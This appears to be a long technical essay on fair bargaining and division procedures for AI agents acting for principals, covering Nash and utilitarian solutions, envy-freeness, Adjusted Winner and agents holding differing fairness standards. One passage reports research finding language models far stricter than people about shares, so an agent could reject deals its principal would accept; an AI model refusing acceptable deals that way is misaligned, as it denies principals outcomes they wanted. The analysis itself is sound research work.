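| 0.5 | 33.3 and 66.7 | 100 and 0 |
| 1 | 50 and 50 | any division |
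| 3 | 75 and 25 | 0 and 100 |
| 10 | 90.9 and 9.1 | 0 and 100 |

B's preferences are the same in every row. The equal-gains solution rewards a developer who writes small numbers, since the agent then needs more chips to reach the same score. The utilitarian solution rewards large numbers, since each chip then adds more to the total. This is the main objection to both solutions, and it's serious if the mediator can't check the numbers.

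People also compare gains when they negotiate. Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, describes a deal in which his company and a partner 2,000 times its size could save $5 million by buying ingredients together. The partner said the money would matter enormously to the smaller firm but very little to itself, and asked for 80% so that both would gain about the same utility. Nalebuff's side replied that if the money mattered so little to the partner, the partner could easily give up 80%.

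That reply appeals to equal sacrifice, which compares how far each side falls short of its best outcome. In the chip problem where B gets 3 points per chip, A's best outcome is 100 points and B's is 300. If A gets 25 chips and B gets 75, both fall short by 75 points. The equal-gains division is the reverse, with 75 chips for A and 25 for B. Even if the developers had a common utility scale, they would still have to decide whether to compare gains, sacrifices or totals.

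### Money, side payments and the coco value

Measuring gains in something outside the agents is one way to stop developers from choosing their own scale. If the unit is computing time, the equal-gains solution gives each side 50 chips. If it is money, and a chip earns A's principal $1 and B's principal $3, A gets 75 chips and B gets 25. A developer can no longer change the division by editing a configuration file, because an auditor can check the earnings. But the two units lead to different divisions, so the developers still have to agree on which unit to use.

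Money has a further advantage if the two sides can pay each other. As the previous section showed, B can then take all the chips, earn $300 and pay A $150. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a blog post, gives a more extreme case in which Alice can exchange each of 100 tokens for a cent and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. Splitting the tokens evenly wastes about $500 million. If Bob takes all the tokens and shares the proceeds, each can have $500 million.

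Payments simplify the problem because every dollar one side gives up is a dollar for the other. The Pareto-optimal agreements then form a straight line with a slope of −1, and the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions all divide the surplus equally. The utilitarian solution allocates the chips the same way but doesn't determine who gets the money, since every split gives the same total.

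A commenter on the post objected that an equal split gives Bob no credit for his much better exchange rate. The author answered that there is no surplus unless both people consent, and that in the imagined case Bob had his advantage by luck. If Bob had paid a lot for it, he should get his costs back before they divide the rest. This seems to me the right reading of the case, and it matters for AI agents, whose principals may have spent heavily on the hardware that makes a chip worth $3.

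In many negotiations, though, either side can help or harm the other if there is no deal, rather than just walk away. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) proposes a rule for two players in this position who can pay each other, called the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. It splits every pair of payoffs (a, b) into two parts. The cooperative part is the average, (a + b)/2, for both players. The competitive part is half the difference, which is (a − b)/2 for the first player and (b − a)/2 for the second. The players take the actions with the highest average payoff, and a payment then adjusts their shares according to how well each would do in a contest over the difference.

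In their smallest example, recast with AI agents as the players, A's agent can carry on with its job, which leaves both principals at $0, or pause it, which costs A's principal $1 and earns B's principal $3. Pausing gives the higher average payoff, $1 per principal. In the contest over the difference, A's agent scores half the amount by which its principal's payoff exceeds that of B's principal. It would score 0 by carrying on and −2 by pausing, so it would carry on, and the score of 0 means that the $1 average needs no adjustment. Each principal should therefore end up with $1, so A's agent pauses and B's principal pays A's principal $2.

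Now suppose A's agent could also jam the network, at a cost of $1 to A's principal and $5 to B's. Pausing is still the best joint action, but jamming scores (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 in the contest, so the coco value rises to $3 for A and falls to −$1 for B. B now pays $4 and ends up worse off than if A's agent had carried on. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses this problem, which arises because each side in the contest tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's. A platform that used the coco value would have to ban sabotage first, or it would reward agents for being able to commit it.

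Kalai and Kalai also limit the rule to two players, because the contest has a well-defined value only for two. The players' private information must concern facts that both can check afterwards, which includes a forecast of market conditions but not someone's enjoyment of a work of art.

### Scales from 0 to 1

A mediator can also remove the effect of the developers' choice of units by rescaling every agent's utilities before adding them. Under relative utilitarianism, which Nalebuff credits to a 1999 paper by Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, each agent's utilities run from 0 to 1 and the mediator maximises the sum. In the bargaining version, 0 is the disagreement payoff and 1 is the agent's best possible payoff.

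In the chip problem, each chip is then worth 0.01 to either agent, whether B's developer wrote 1, 3 or 10. The agents' utilities add up to 1 in every division that uses all the chips, so the rule ranks a 50/50 split no higher than giving everything to A. Breaking the tie in favour of equal gains would give each side 50 chips, but that requires a second principle. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) found a similar combination. They showed that the two-person rules satisfying Myerson's linearity and a weak form of Pareto optimality are utilitarian rules with what they call "egalitarian tie-breaking".

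When the tie does break, it can oddly favor the agent that needs fewer chips. If B can use only 60 chips, each one is worth 1/60 to B and 1/100 to A, so B gets all 60. Rescaling also removes the comparison that motivated this approach, since the hospital and the advertiser both end up with a scale from 0 to 1.

Another method rescales every agent's utilities to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from their mean. Treutlein reports that the method's defenders see it as giving each agent equal voting power. If we treat all divisions of the chips as equally likely, the method gives the same tie in the original problem and the same 60 chips for B in the capped one. The mediator has to decide which outcomes to include in the average and how likely each one is, and those choices can change the result.

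### Choosing the agreement or choosing the weights

Treutlein argues against any procedure that normalises utilities and then accepts whatever agreement maximises their sum. In his example, two players would each get 0 if they pursued their own interests. One possible compromise gives player 1 a payoff of −1 and player 2 a payoff of 3. Their utilities have the same variance, so normalising doesn't change their relative weights, and the compromise has the highest sum even though player 1 would be better off refusing it. Treutlein concludes that it is better to choose an agreement directly, using a rule, such as the Nash solution, that guarantees each side at least its disagreement payoff.

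The example is less damaging than it looks, because no outcome gives player 1 more than 0, which left the players nothing to bargain over. A mediator could first exclude every agreement that either side would refuse, then maximise the sum over the rest. This protects both sides from losses but doesn't guarantee either a gain. Under the utilitarian solution, for example, A gets zero chips.

In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2023) defends weighted sums by arguing that a mediator should be as consistent about risk as the agents are. Suppose two agents want a single server that they can't share. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, the mediator must toss a coin rather than give the server to either agent outright. But a mediator that follows expected utility must value the toss at the average of the two direct awards, so it can't prefer the toss to both. Relative utilitarianism treats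 all three options as equally good. Peitler proves that it is the only rule that combines this kind of consistency with scale invariance, Pareto optimality, a weak form of symmetry and a weak form of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Many people would still prefer the toss. Peitler suggests that they may value a public procedure that gives both sides a chance, want a way to break ties, or worry that the arbitrator has a favourite. None of these reasons requires the mediator to depart from expected utility. He also cites the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. But his argument assumes an unbiased arbitrator, which is a strong assumption when the company that runs the mediator also owns one of the agents.

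The two positions are closer than they appear. Treutlein points out that every Pareto-optimal agreement maximises some weighted sum, so a mediator can pick an agreement first and work out the weights afterwards. Peitler doesn't require the weights to stay the same across problems. They still disagree about whether a mediator may insist on an even split or a coin toss when the options have the same weighted sum, and the outcome of the chip problem depends entirely on the answer.

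### Calibrating scales to the principals' welfare

If gains are compared to find out who benefits more, the most direct reply to the rescaling objection is to scale the utilities so that one point represents the same benefit on both sides. Each agent's choices between lotteries fix the ratios between its own gains, and both solutions measure gains from the disagreement point. The mediator therefore needs only one conversion rate between the two scales. If it can establish that a day's delay harms the hospital as much as a month's delay harms the advertiser, it can work out every other comparison from that.

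For the hospital, the evidence for that exchange rate might include how long the waiting list is and what happens to patients whose scans are late. For the advertiser, it might include lost sales and the price of renting computing time elsewhere. The mediator should use the same method for both principals and preferably rely on records that existed before either developer knew about the negotiation. Somebody also has to decide whose welfare counts, since the patients aren't the hospital's owners.

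Bids are easier to collect. The side-payments post suggests a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by misstating what the item is worth to them. The post acknowledges that this works only if everyone has enough money to express their preferences. Bids measure willingness to pay, so a rich advertiser could outbid a poor hospital for chips that would do far more good in the hospital.

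Not everyone would use an exchange rate even if it were reliable. Rachmilevitch suggests reading scale invariance as a principle of justice, under which your share of a pie shouldn't depend on how intensely the other person wants it. On this view, the equal-gains solution is wrong to give B's agent fewer chips because its principal benefits more from each one. It would also be wrong to give A's agent none because its principal benefits less.

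Rachmilevitch also considers a mediator who wants a division that doesn't depend on units and gives each side at least the smaller of its payoffs under the equal-gains and utilitarian solutions. If B's developer writes 1.01 points per chip, the equal-gains solution gives B about 49.8 chips and the utilitarian solution gives it all 100, so B must get at least 49.8. If the developer writes 0.99 instead, A must get at least 49.8. The division can't depend on which number the developer wrote, so both guarantees apply. Numbers closer to 1 bring both guarantees closer to 50, so each side must get exactly 50 chips. For two-sided problems in general, he reports that the Nash solution is the only continuous, scale-invariant rule with this guarantee. With three or more agents, no scale-invariant rule can provide it.

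## The case for envy-free division of several goods

A mediator needs an exchange rate between two agents' utility scales to compare their gains, and it may have no good evidence for one. When the agents are sharing several goods, envy-freeness is a test of fairness that doesn't need an exchange rate. A division is envy-free if neither agent, judging by its own utilities, would rather have the other's share.

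The economist Duncan Foley introduced this criterion in 1967. It only compares two bundles of goods from one person's point of view, regardless of how well off the other person is. Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, point out that it differs from envy in the everyday sense, which is about someone else being better off.

Suppose A and B share a computing cluster for three periods: tonight (X), tomorrow (Y) and the weekend (Z). A's job is urgent and B's can wait, so their developers assign these points:

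| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The agents can split any period, half a period is worth half its points, and points add up across periods. It makes sense for A to get X and B to get Z, which leaves Y. If A gets all of Y, A values its own share at 90 and B's at 10, while B values both shares at 50. If B gets all of Y, A values both shares at 50, while B values its own at 80 and A's at 20. Neither agent envies the other in either case, or for any split of Y in between.

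Multiplying B's points by 10 doesn't affect this, because B's values for both shares go up tenfold. But envy-freeness doesn't determine who gets Y, so the mediator also needs a procedure for choosing among the envy-free divisions.

### Proportionality and goods that can't be split

A division among n agents is proportional if each agent gets at least 1/n of the total value, measured by its own utilities. With two agents and additive utilities, proportionality is the same as envy-freeness, since a share worth at least half of everything is worth at least as much as the rest. With three agents, envy-freeness is stricter. An agent that values its own share at 40 points out of 100 has more than a third, but it will envy another agent whose share it values at 60.

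If the goods are divisible, the mediator can always satisfy both conditions by giving everyone an equal part of every good. But this is wasteful. In the cluster example, each agent gets 50 points, but if A swapped its half of Z for B's half of X, A would have 70 and B would have 65.

If the goods are indivisible, there may be no division that satisfies either condition. Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, give the simplest case, in which there are more agents than goods, so some agent gets nothing. Theorists therefore use a weaker condition, envy-freeness up to one good, which allows an agent to envy another's share only if removing some single good from that share would end the envy.

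Two agents can always meet this condition by taking turns to pick. The agent that picks second likes each of its picks at least as much as the other's next pick, so only the other's first pick can make it envious. But the guarantee is weak when one good is worth far more than the rest. Suppose both agents value a server at 80 points and two software licences at 10 each. Taking turns gives one agent the server and a licence, worth 90, and leaves the other with 10. This still meets the condition because the second agent would not envy the first if the server were removed.

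A stricter condition, envy-freeness up to any good, requires the envy to disappear whichever good we remove. It rules out that division, because removing the licence still leaves the server. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) gives an example with three agents and eight goods in which no division satisfies the stricter condition. In that example, an agent's points for a set of goods are not always the sum of its points for each good. When they are, *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) reports that a suitable division always exists for up to three agents, and that nobody knows whether one exists in general for four or more. The same paper shows that when agents divide tasks that none of them wants, the condition can be impossible to satisfy for any number of agents from four up.

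### Adjusted Winner

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed Adjusted Winner for two sides that are dividing several divisible goods. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, describe how it works:

1. Each side distributes the same number of points, say 100, over the goods.

2. The mediator gives each good to the side that assigned it more points. In the cluster example, A gets X and Y, worth 90, and B gets Z, worth 50.

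3. The side with more points hands over goods until the totals are equal. It starts with the good for which the ratio of its own points to the other side's is lowest. For A, the ratio is 40/30 for Y and 50/20 for X, so A starts with Y. If a fraction t of Y moves to B, the totals are equal when 90 − 40t = 50 + 30t. This gives t = 4/7, so B gets about 57% of Y, and each side has 67.1 points.

A hands over Y first because it loses only 1.33 points for every point B gains, compared with 2.5 points for X. This ordering makes the result Pareto-optimal. The result is also envy-free, because splitting every good in half would give each side 50 points, and the best equal division gives each at least that many. Aziz and colleagues prove that Adjusted Winner is the only procedure that is Pareto-optimal, equalises the totals and splits at most one good.

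The last step compares A's points with B's, but it avoids the earlier problem because everybody gets the same number of points. If B's developer writes 200, 300 and 500, the mediator divides them by 10 and the outcome is the same. Without that rule, B would win all three goods in step 2, then have to give A all of X and Y and 80% of Z before the totals matched at 98 points each. B would envy A, since it would value A's share at 902 points.

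Adjusted Winner thus assumes that the whole set of goods is worth the same to each side. If the agents get nothing without a deal, each side's largest possible gain is the whole set, so the procedure selects the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

### Maximum Nash welfare

The mediator can instead choose the division with the largest product of utilities, which is the Nash solution when failing to agree is worth 0 to everyone. Researchers on fair division call this rule maximum Nash welfare. If B gets a fraction t of Y, the product is (90 − 40t)(50 + 30t), which is largest when t is 7/24, or about 29%. A then has about 78.3 points and B has 58.75.

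A does better here than under Adjusted Winner. If each agent starts with 67.1 points, moving 1% of Y back to A raises A's total by 0.6% and lowers B's by 0.45%, so the product of their totals goes up.

This rule also works when goods can't be split. If Y must go whole to one agent, A gets it, because the product is then 90 × 50 = 4,500, compared with 50 × 80 = 4,000 if B gets it. In the server example, the rule gives one agent the server and the other both licences, since 80 × 20 is more than 90 × 10. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved that when an agent's points for a bundle are the sum of its points for each good, the result is always Pareto-optimal and envy-free up to one good, as Suksompong's *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (2022) reports.

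To prove the envy result, suppose A values its own share at u and B's share at v, B values its own share at w, and A envies B. Let a and b be the values to A and B of the good in B's share with the lowest ratio b/a. Moving this good to A can't raise the product of their utilities, which is already at its maximum, so (u + a)(w − b) ≤ uw. This rearranges to u + a ≥ w × a/b. Since b/a is the lowest ratio in B's share, it is no higher than the ratio for the whole share, w/v, and so w × a/b ≥ v. Therefore u ≥ v − a, which means that removing this one good from B's share would eliminate A's envy.

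Celine and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no other rule that maximises some function of the agents' utilities has this guarantee, even if we relax it to envy-freeness or proportionality up to k goods, for any fixed k. The chip problem from earlier sections helps show why. Proportionality up to k goods means that neither agent may fall more than k chips short of half. The equal-gains solution gives B a quarter of the chips and the utilitarian solution gives A none, so with enough chips, both solutions leave one agent more than k chips short. A rule that always meets this standard can't let the points per chip affect the split, and only a function that depends on the product of the utilities achieves this.

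This is a strong argument for scale invariance because it starts from a condition about envy or fair shares and does not assume anything about rescaling. The argument has an exception when every utility must be a whole number, as in many points tables. Celine and colleagues note that the maximum harmonic welfare rule is then also envy-free up to one good.

### Competitive equilibrium from equal budgets

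For divisible goods, a more familiar procedure reaches the same division as maximising the Nash product. The mediator gives each agent 100 tokens that are worthless outside the procedure, then looks for prices at which the agents' favourite affordable bundles together use up exactly the goods available.

In the cluster example, the prices are 63.8 tokens for X, 51.1 for Y and 85.1 for Z. A gets 0.78 points per token from X or Y but only 0.12 from Z, so it buys all of X and spends its remaining 36.2 tokens on 71% of Y. B gets 0.59 points per token from Y or Z and 0.31 from X, so it buys all of Z and the other 29% of Y. This division has the largest product.

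The match follows from maximizing the product. A's 40 points for Y are 51% of its total of 78.3, and B's 30 points are 51% of its total of 58.75. If those percentages differed, moving a little of Y to the agent with the higher percentage would raise the product. The common percentage serves as the price of Y in tokens. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel report in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (2012) that the two methods agree for a large class of utility functions, including some where the goods are useful only in combination.

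Equal budgets also explain why nobody is envious: A could have bought B's bundle but preferred its own. Since the tokens aren't money, a rich advertiser can't outbid a poor hospital. Cole and colleagues discuss a real auction of this kind, held in Czechoslovakia in the early 1990s. Each citizen could buy 1,000 vouchers for about $35 and use them to bid for shares in 1,491 state-owned firms. Over 90% of those eligible took part.

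The method can fail with indivisible goods. If there is only one server, both agents want it at any price up to 100 tokens, and neither can afford it at a higher price.

Here is what B gets in the cluster example before and after its developer multiplies its points by 10:

| Procedure | B assigns 20, 30, 50 | B assigns 200, 300, 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Winner | Z and 57% of Y | Z and 57% of Y |
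| Adjusted Winner without equal point totals | Z and 57% of Y | 20% of Z |
| Maximum Nash welfare or equal budgets | Z and 29% of Y | Z and 29% of Y |
| Largest sum of points | Z | everything |

### Misreporting and the price of honesty

A developer can gain from these procedures by lying about how much it values one good compared with another, though not by multiplying all its points by 10. Suppose B knows A's points and claims 48 for X, 41 for Y and 11 for Z. Adjusted Winner then gives B both Y and Z in step 2 and moves only 2.5% of Y back to A. By B's true utilities, its share rises from 67.1 points to 79.3, while A's share drops to 51. Under maximum Nash welfare, the same lie raises B's share from 58.75 points to 79.7.

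Misreporting can do only limited damage. Aziz and colleagues show that a side that reports honestly to Adjusted Winner always gets at least half of the total value, whatever the other side claims. So if both sides lie and neither can do better by changing its report, the result is still envy-free by their true utilities. For maximum Nash welfare with divisible goods, *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (2023) cites a proof that an agent can at most double its utility by misreporting.

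Cole and colleagues designed a procedure that removes the motive to lie without using money. The mediator first finds the division with the largest product. It then gives each agent only a fraction of its share and discards the rest. The fraction depends on how much the agent's presence reduces what the others get. In the cluster example, B would have 100 points without A and has 58.75 with A, so A keeps 58.75% of its share. By the same reasoning, B keeps 78.3%.

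A ends up with its true utility for its share, times B's reported utility, divided by 100. A can't influence the 100, and if A is honest, the mediator chooses the division that makes the product of these two utilities as large as possible, so A can't do better by lying.

Under this procedure, both agents end up with only 46 points, less than the 50 they would get from splitting every good in half, which requires no reports. The procedure compares better with an equal split when the agents want very different things, or when there are many of them. With 100 agents, an equal split guarantees each one only a hundredth of the total value. Cole and colleagues' procedure guarantees every agent at least 37% of what it would get under maximum Nash welfare with honest reports, however many agents there are. They also prove that no procedure that makes honesty optimal can guarantee two agents more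 than 75% of that amount, and that this ceiling falls towards 50% as the number of agents grows.

### Do people care about envy-freeness?

Herreiner and Puppe tested this at the University of Bonn with 204 participants, who bargained in pairs or groups of three over goods worth different amounts of cash to each person. They could see each other's values and exchange messages, and if they ran out of time, they earned nothing for that round.

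In one problem, the participants could choose a division worth 46 to the first and 47 to the second, but the first valued the second's goods at 60. An envy-free alternative was worth 55 to the first and 38 to the second. Of the 23 pairs, 21 chose the nearly equal payoffs and one chose the envy-free division. Across three problems of this type, 62 of 72 pairs chose nearly equal payoffs and four chose the envy-free division. In three similar problems where the nearly equal division was also envy-free, 66 of 72 pairs chose it. That difference is small but statistically significant, and Herreiner and Puppe conclude that envy-freeness matters mainly when simpler criteria don't determine which division to choose.

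The groups of three also had money to share. In one case, the obvious way to assign the goods gave payoffs of 45, 40 and 45, but the third person would have gained 5 by having the first person's good. Each group had 8 units of money, enough to compensate the third person, but half of the 16 groups instead gave 6 units to the second person and 1 to each of the others, leaving everyone with 46.

This is good evidence that people prefer equal payoffs when they can see them, but weaker evidence about cases where they can't. The goods in the experiment were only tokens for cash, so the participants could compare payoffs on a common scale, and Herreiner and Puppe themselves suspect that laboratory experiments make such comparisons unusually easy. The argument for envy-freeness is strongest when no such scale exists, as with two agents whose developers chose their points independently.

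### What language models consider fair

Language models, by contrast, seem to favor envy-freeness over equal payoffs. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models, all now old, to divide goods fairly among other people, using problems that human participants had already answered. The models rarely proposed the most equal payoffs unless that division was also envy-free. However, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose from a list of divisions, they consistently preferred equal payoffs. The models may therefore have proposed envy-free divisions partly because those were easier to find.

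*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, judge a share of their own. Each problem divided ten items among four people. The models almost always accepted envy-free divisions but were much stricter than people about other divisions. In one comparison, everyone could see who got what, and the shares were proportional or met one of two weaker standards. People found 86% of these shares acceptable, compared with 19% for GPT-5.6-Terra.

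Han and colleagues warn that an agent this strict could reject deals its principal would have been happy with. The concern is real for indivisible goods, where an envy-free division often doesn't exist. But they asked the models for judgments in a stylised story about pirates, and an agent with instructions from a principal may well behave differently in a negotiation. The wording of the question also mattered. The models tended to apply a standard of fairness when asked whether a share was acceptable, but mostly considered their own payoff when asked whether to swap.

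### Single goods, existing rights and joint plans

Envy-freeness is much less useful when there is only one divisible good, because the agents have no differences in taste to exploit and the test only requires equal quantities. In the chip problem, whichever agent has fewer chips would prefer the other's share, so the only envy-free division that uses all the chips is 50 each. This is still true if B can use at most 60 chips. That counts against the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives A 62.5 chips, because B would envy A's share.

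The procedures also treat the goods as unowned. Suppose A already has the right to use the cluster tonight and tomorrow. Those periods are worth 90 points to A, so it would refuse the 67.1 points it gets from Adjusted Winner. The mediator would have to subtract each side's disagreement payoff first, as the bargaining solutions do, and the result might then not be envy-free.

Many negotiations don't produce shares. In the dispute over freight depots, SkyDrop and the other parties were negotiating noise controls and workforce terms that would apply to all of them, so they had nothing to swap with one another. Adjusted Winner can sometimes handle such cases by treating each issue as a good that one side wins. Aziz and colleagues cite an analysis that found the agreement between Israel and Egypt during Jimmy Carter's presidency was very close to what the procedure would have predicted.

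This works only if the sides can settle each issue separately and the value of a package is the sum of its points. If longer opening hours are worth more to SkyDrop when the noise limits are loose, no fixed number of points for opening hours is correct. And if two agents must choose one delivery schedule for a shared fleet, the mediator has to compare whole plans and again choose between bargaining solutions.

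## The case for agents that accept more than one standard of fairness

Economists have argued about bargaining rules since 1950 without settling on one, so developers probably won't settle on one either. In the chip problem, suppose A's developer favors equal gains and B's developer favors the Nash solution. A's agent asks for 75 chips and B's agent asks for 50. Good arguments support both requests, but the requests add up to 125 chips, and if neither agent accepts less, both get nothing.

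Normative disagreement is a conflict between agents that follow different reasonable standards of what makes an agreement fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) gave the first full account of the problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They considered companies that train their agents separately and deploy them without first agreeing on a standard. To address the problem, they proposed agents that accept several standards and can switch between them.

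### A game with several fair outcomes

Their main example is a variant of a well-known game. We can picture it as two agents booking concert tickets for principals who want to go together. If both agents choose Bach, agent 1 gets 4 points and agent 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose different concerts, both get 0.

The utilitarian solution is Bach, because its payoffs of 4 and 1 have a larger total than Stravinsky's 2 and 2, and the equal-gains solution is Stravinsky. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains, which is 4 for either concert. A fair coin toss that both agents can see has expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5, so the Nash solution is to toss the coin. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also the coin toss, because it gives each agent 75% of its best payoff. If a utilitarian agent meets an equal-gains agent, they book different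 concerts and get nothing.

Suppose one concert were worth 15 to agent 1 and 10 to agent 2, and the other were worth 1 to agent 1 and 11 to agent 2. Agent 2 would prefer the second concert, but Stastny and colleagues argue that no standard that treats both sides impartially would select it. They assume that developers won't insist on such outcomes, so the only remaining disagreements are between standards that someone could reasonably hold.

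The conflict also disappears when the game is symmetric. If the concerts are worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial standard permits a coin toss. Doubling agent 2's points in the original game gives (4, 2) and (2, 4), which is also symmetric. Developers can therefore create or remove a normative disagreement by changing the units if the points only record preferences, whereas the agents have a real difference to resolve if the points are dollars.

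### Experiments with separately trained agents

Stastny and colleagues first trained agents on two games with a single cooperative outcome. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for any coin it picks up and loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of its colour, so the best plan is for each to collect only coins of its own colour.

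The experiments also used two games that leave room for normative disagreement: a repeated version of the concert game and a modified Coin Game. In the latter, the players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together. Doing this every time gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more. Each of the other coins is available only to the player of its colour, and under a standard that gives weight to inequality, the worse-off player may take some of these.

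Some of the agents used Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect what the other agent learns. LOLA has no explicit standard of fairness. The other agents used a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), in which the developer chooses a standard and the agent learns a cooperative policy that does best by that standard. The agent also learns a punishment policy, which it uses when its partner departs from the cooperative policy. Some amTFT agents had the utilitarian standard, and others had one that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the total.

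The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately. They scored each pair by the standard most favorable to its result, so any outcome that was ideal by one of the standards could get full marks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, these pairs usually cooperated. In the other two games, pairs with the same standard did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs with different standards did much worse.

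The loss could depend on which agent held which standard. In the modified Coin Game, two utilitarian amTFT agents scored 0.82 out of 1. A utilitarian player 1 and an inequality-averse player 2 scored 0.12, but with the standards swapped, the score was apparently 0.92. This is probably because the swapped agents gave way to each other, so the worse-off player didn't claim extra coins and the better-off player had nothing to punish. In the concert game, however, agents that give way to each other can still get nothing. This happens if agent 1 holds out for Stravinsky and agent 2 for Bach, each insisting on the concert that is worse for itself.

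There are reasons not to put much weight on the exact scores. In the modified Coin Game, LOLA mostly learned fairly equal outcomes, so different standards caused little extra loss there. The researchers also discarded some runs, including those in which a supposedly utilitarian agent had learned the equal outcome in the concert game. The agents were small neural networks, and amTFT had full knowledge of its partner's rewards. But the basic problem doesn't depend on these details, because any two agents that stick to different concerts in the concert game get 0.

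### Switching between standards

An ordinary amTFT agent handles normative disagreement badly. In the concert game, it has no way to respond to a partner that follows another standard. In the modified Coin Game, it sometimes mistakes its partner's standard for cheating and punishes it. Stastny and colleagues therefore gave the agent a set of standards and a procedure for using them:

1. Start with one standard from the set, chosen at random or by preference.
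2. If the partner seems to be following a different standard, choose again from the set.
3. If the partner is cheating, punish it as before.

The agent checks whether its partner is following a different standard before it checks for cheating, so it doesn't punish a partner for an honest disagreement. In the concert game, pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common. Accepting more than one standard also helped when only one agent did so. In the modified Coin Game, giving player 2 both standards raised its score with a utilitarian player 1 from 0.12 to 0.69.

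Suppose both agents in the concert game accept both standards and choose between them at random until they match. Each attempt has a 50% chance of matching, so they need two attempts on average. They then settle on Bach half the time and Stravinsky half the time, for average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Apart from the rounds they lose before matching, they do as well as if they had agreed on the Nash solution, even though neither agent has it in its set of accepted standards.

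### What flexibility costs

A flexible agent ends up on its rigid partner's terms, because it keeps changing its standard until the two match and the partner never moves. Suppose developer 1 prefers the utilitarian standard and developer 2 prefers equal gains. Ignoring the first few rounds, the payoffs in the concert game are:

| | Agent 2 accepts both standards | Agent 2 insists on equal gains |
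|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 accepts both standards | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Agent 1 insists on the utilitarian standard | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each developer does better with a rigid agent if the other's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is rigid. Game theorists call this game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. With these payoffs, a developer expects to do better with a rigid agent if it thinks the chance of meeting a rigid partner is below one in three. The developers are now bargaining over their agents' settings instead of the concert.

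Stastny and colleagues also show that the trade-off doesn't depend on their algorithm. A pair of strategies is stable if neither agent could gain by changing only its own. Suppose a utilitarian agent 1 got more than 2 points against an equal-gains agent 2. Then an agent 1 that was meant to follow equal gains, and get 2 points, would gain by switching to the utilitarian strategy, so the equal-gains pair wouldn't be stable. By the same reasoning, agent 2 can't get more than 1 point. So if each standard has a stable pair of strategies, agents that hold different standards can get at most 2 and 1. An agent that does better than this against a range of partners can be exploited by some of them.

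### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

An agent can be flexible but less exploitable by accepting an unfair offer only with some probability. Suppose it considers an even split of the 100 chips fair, and its partner demands 60 in a final offer. The agent accepts with a probability just under 50/60, or about 83%. The demand is then worth just under 60 × 50/60 = 50 chips to a risk-neutral partner, which would have done slightly better by asking for 50.

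The agent can expect about 33.3 chips, compared with 40 if it always accepted. On average, 16.7 chips go to waste, and compared with an even split, nearly all of that loss falls on the agent that sometimes refuses. The loss grows with the demand:

| Partner's demand | Chance of acceptance | Partner's expected chips | Agent's expected chips | Expected waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | just under 83.3% | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
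| 75 | just under 66.7% | 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 90 | just under 55.6% | 50 | 5.6 | 44.4 |

This policy is still better for both sides than refusing every unfair offer, but it makes sense only if the partner or its developer anticipates it and demands less. Against a partner that never changes its demand, the refusals only waste chips. A refusal also has to be final. If the partner can repeat its demand once, it has a 97% chance of getting 60 chips, so the demand is worth about 58 chips on average.

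The agent needs to know how much its partner gains from each offer, but it doesn't need an exchange rate between its own utility and the partner's. The ratio 50/60 compares two of the partner's own gains, both measured from its disagreement payoff, so rescaling the partner's utilities doesn't change the ratio. An agent can therefore use the policy with any standard of fairness.

Agents that sincerely disagree about what is fair can waste less. Suppose the agent considers a 50/50 split fair, its partner really considers 60/40 in its own favor fair, and each refuses to let the other profit from its own standard. They can agree that each gets just under what the other considers its fair share. The partner then gets almost 50 chips and the agent almost 40, which leaves about 10 unused. Neither developer can gain by giving its agent a more self-serving standard, because each agent's share depends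 on the other's standard.

In the concert game, the same approach gives agent 1 just under 2 points and agent 2 just under 1, which is almost exactly the ceiling that Stastny and colleagues derived. The agents can reach these payoffs with a lottery that gives Bach, Stravinsky and no deal about a one-third chance each. Both would do better by tossing a coin between the concerts, but they accept less to ensure that neither side benefits from being stubborn.

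### Safe Pareto improvements

Principals can also leave the disagreement unresolved but reduce the damage it does. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, no matter how the agents would have bargained under the original instructions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) explains the idea with two countries that both claim an oil-rich desert.

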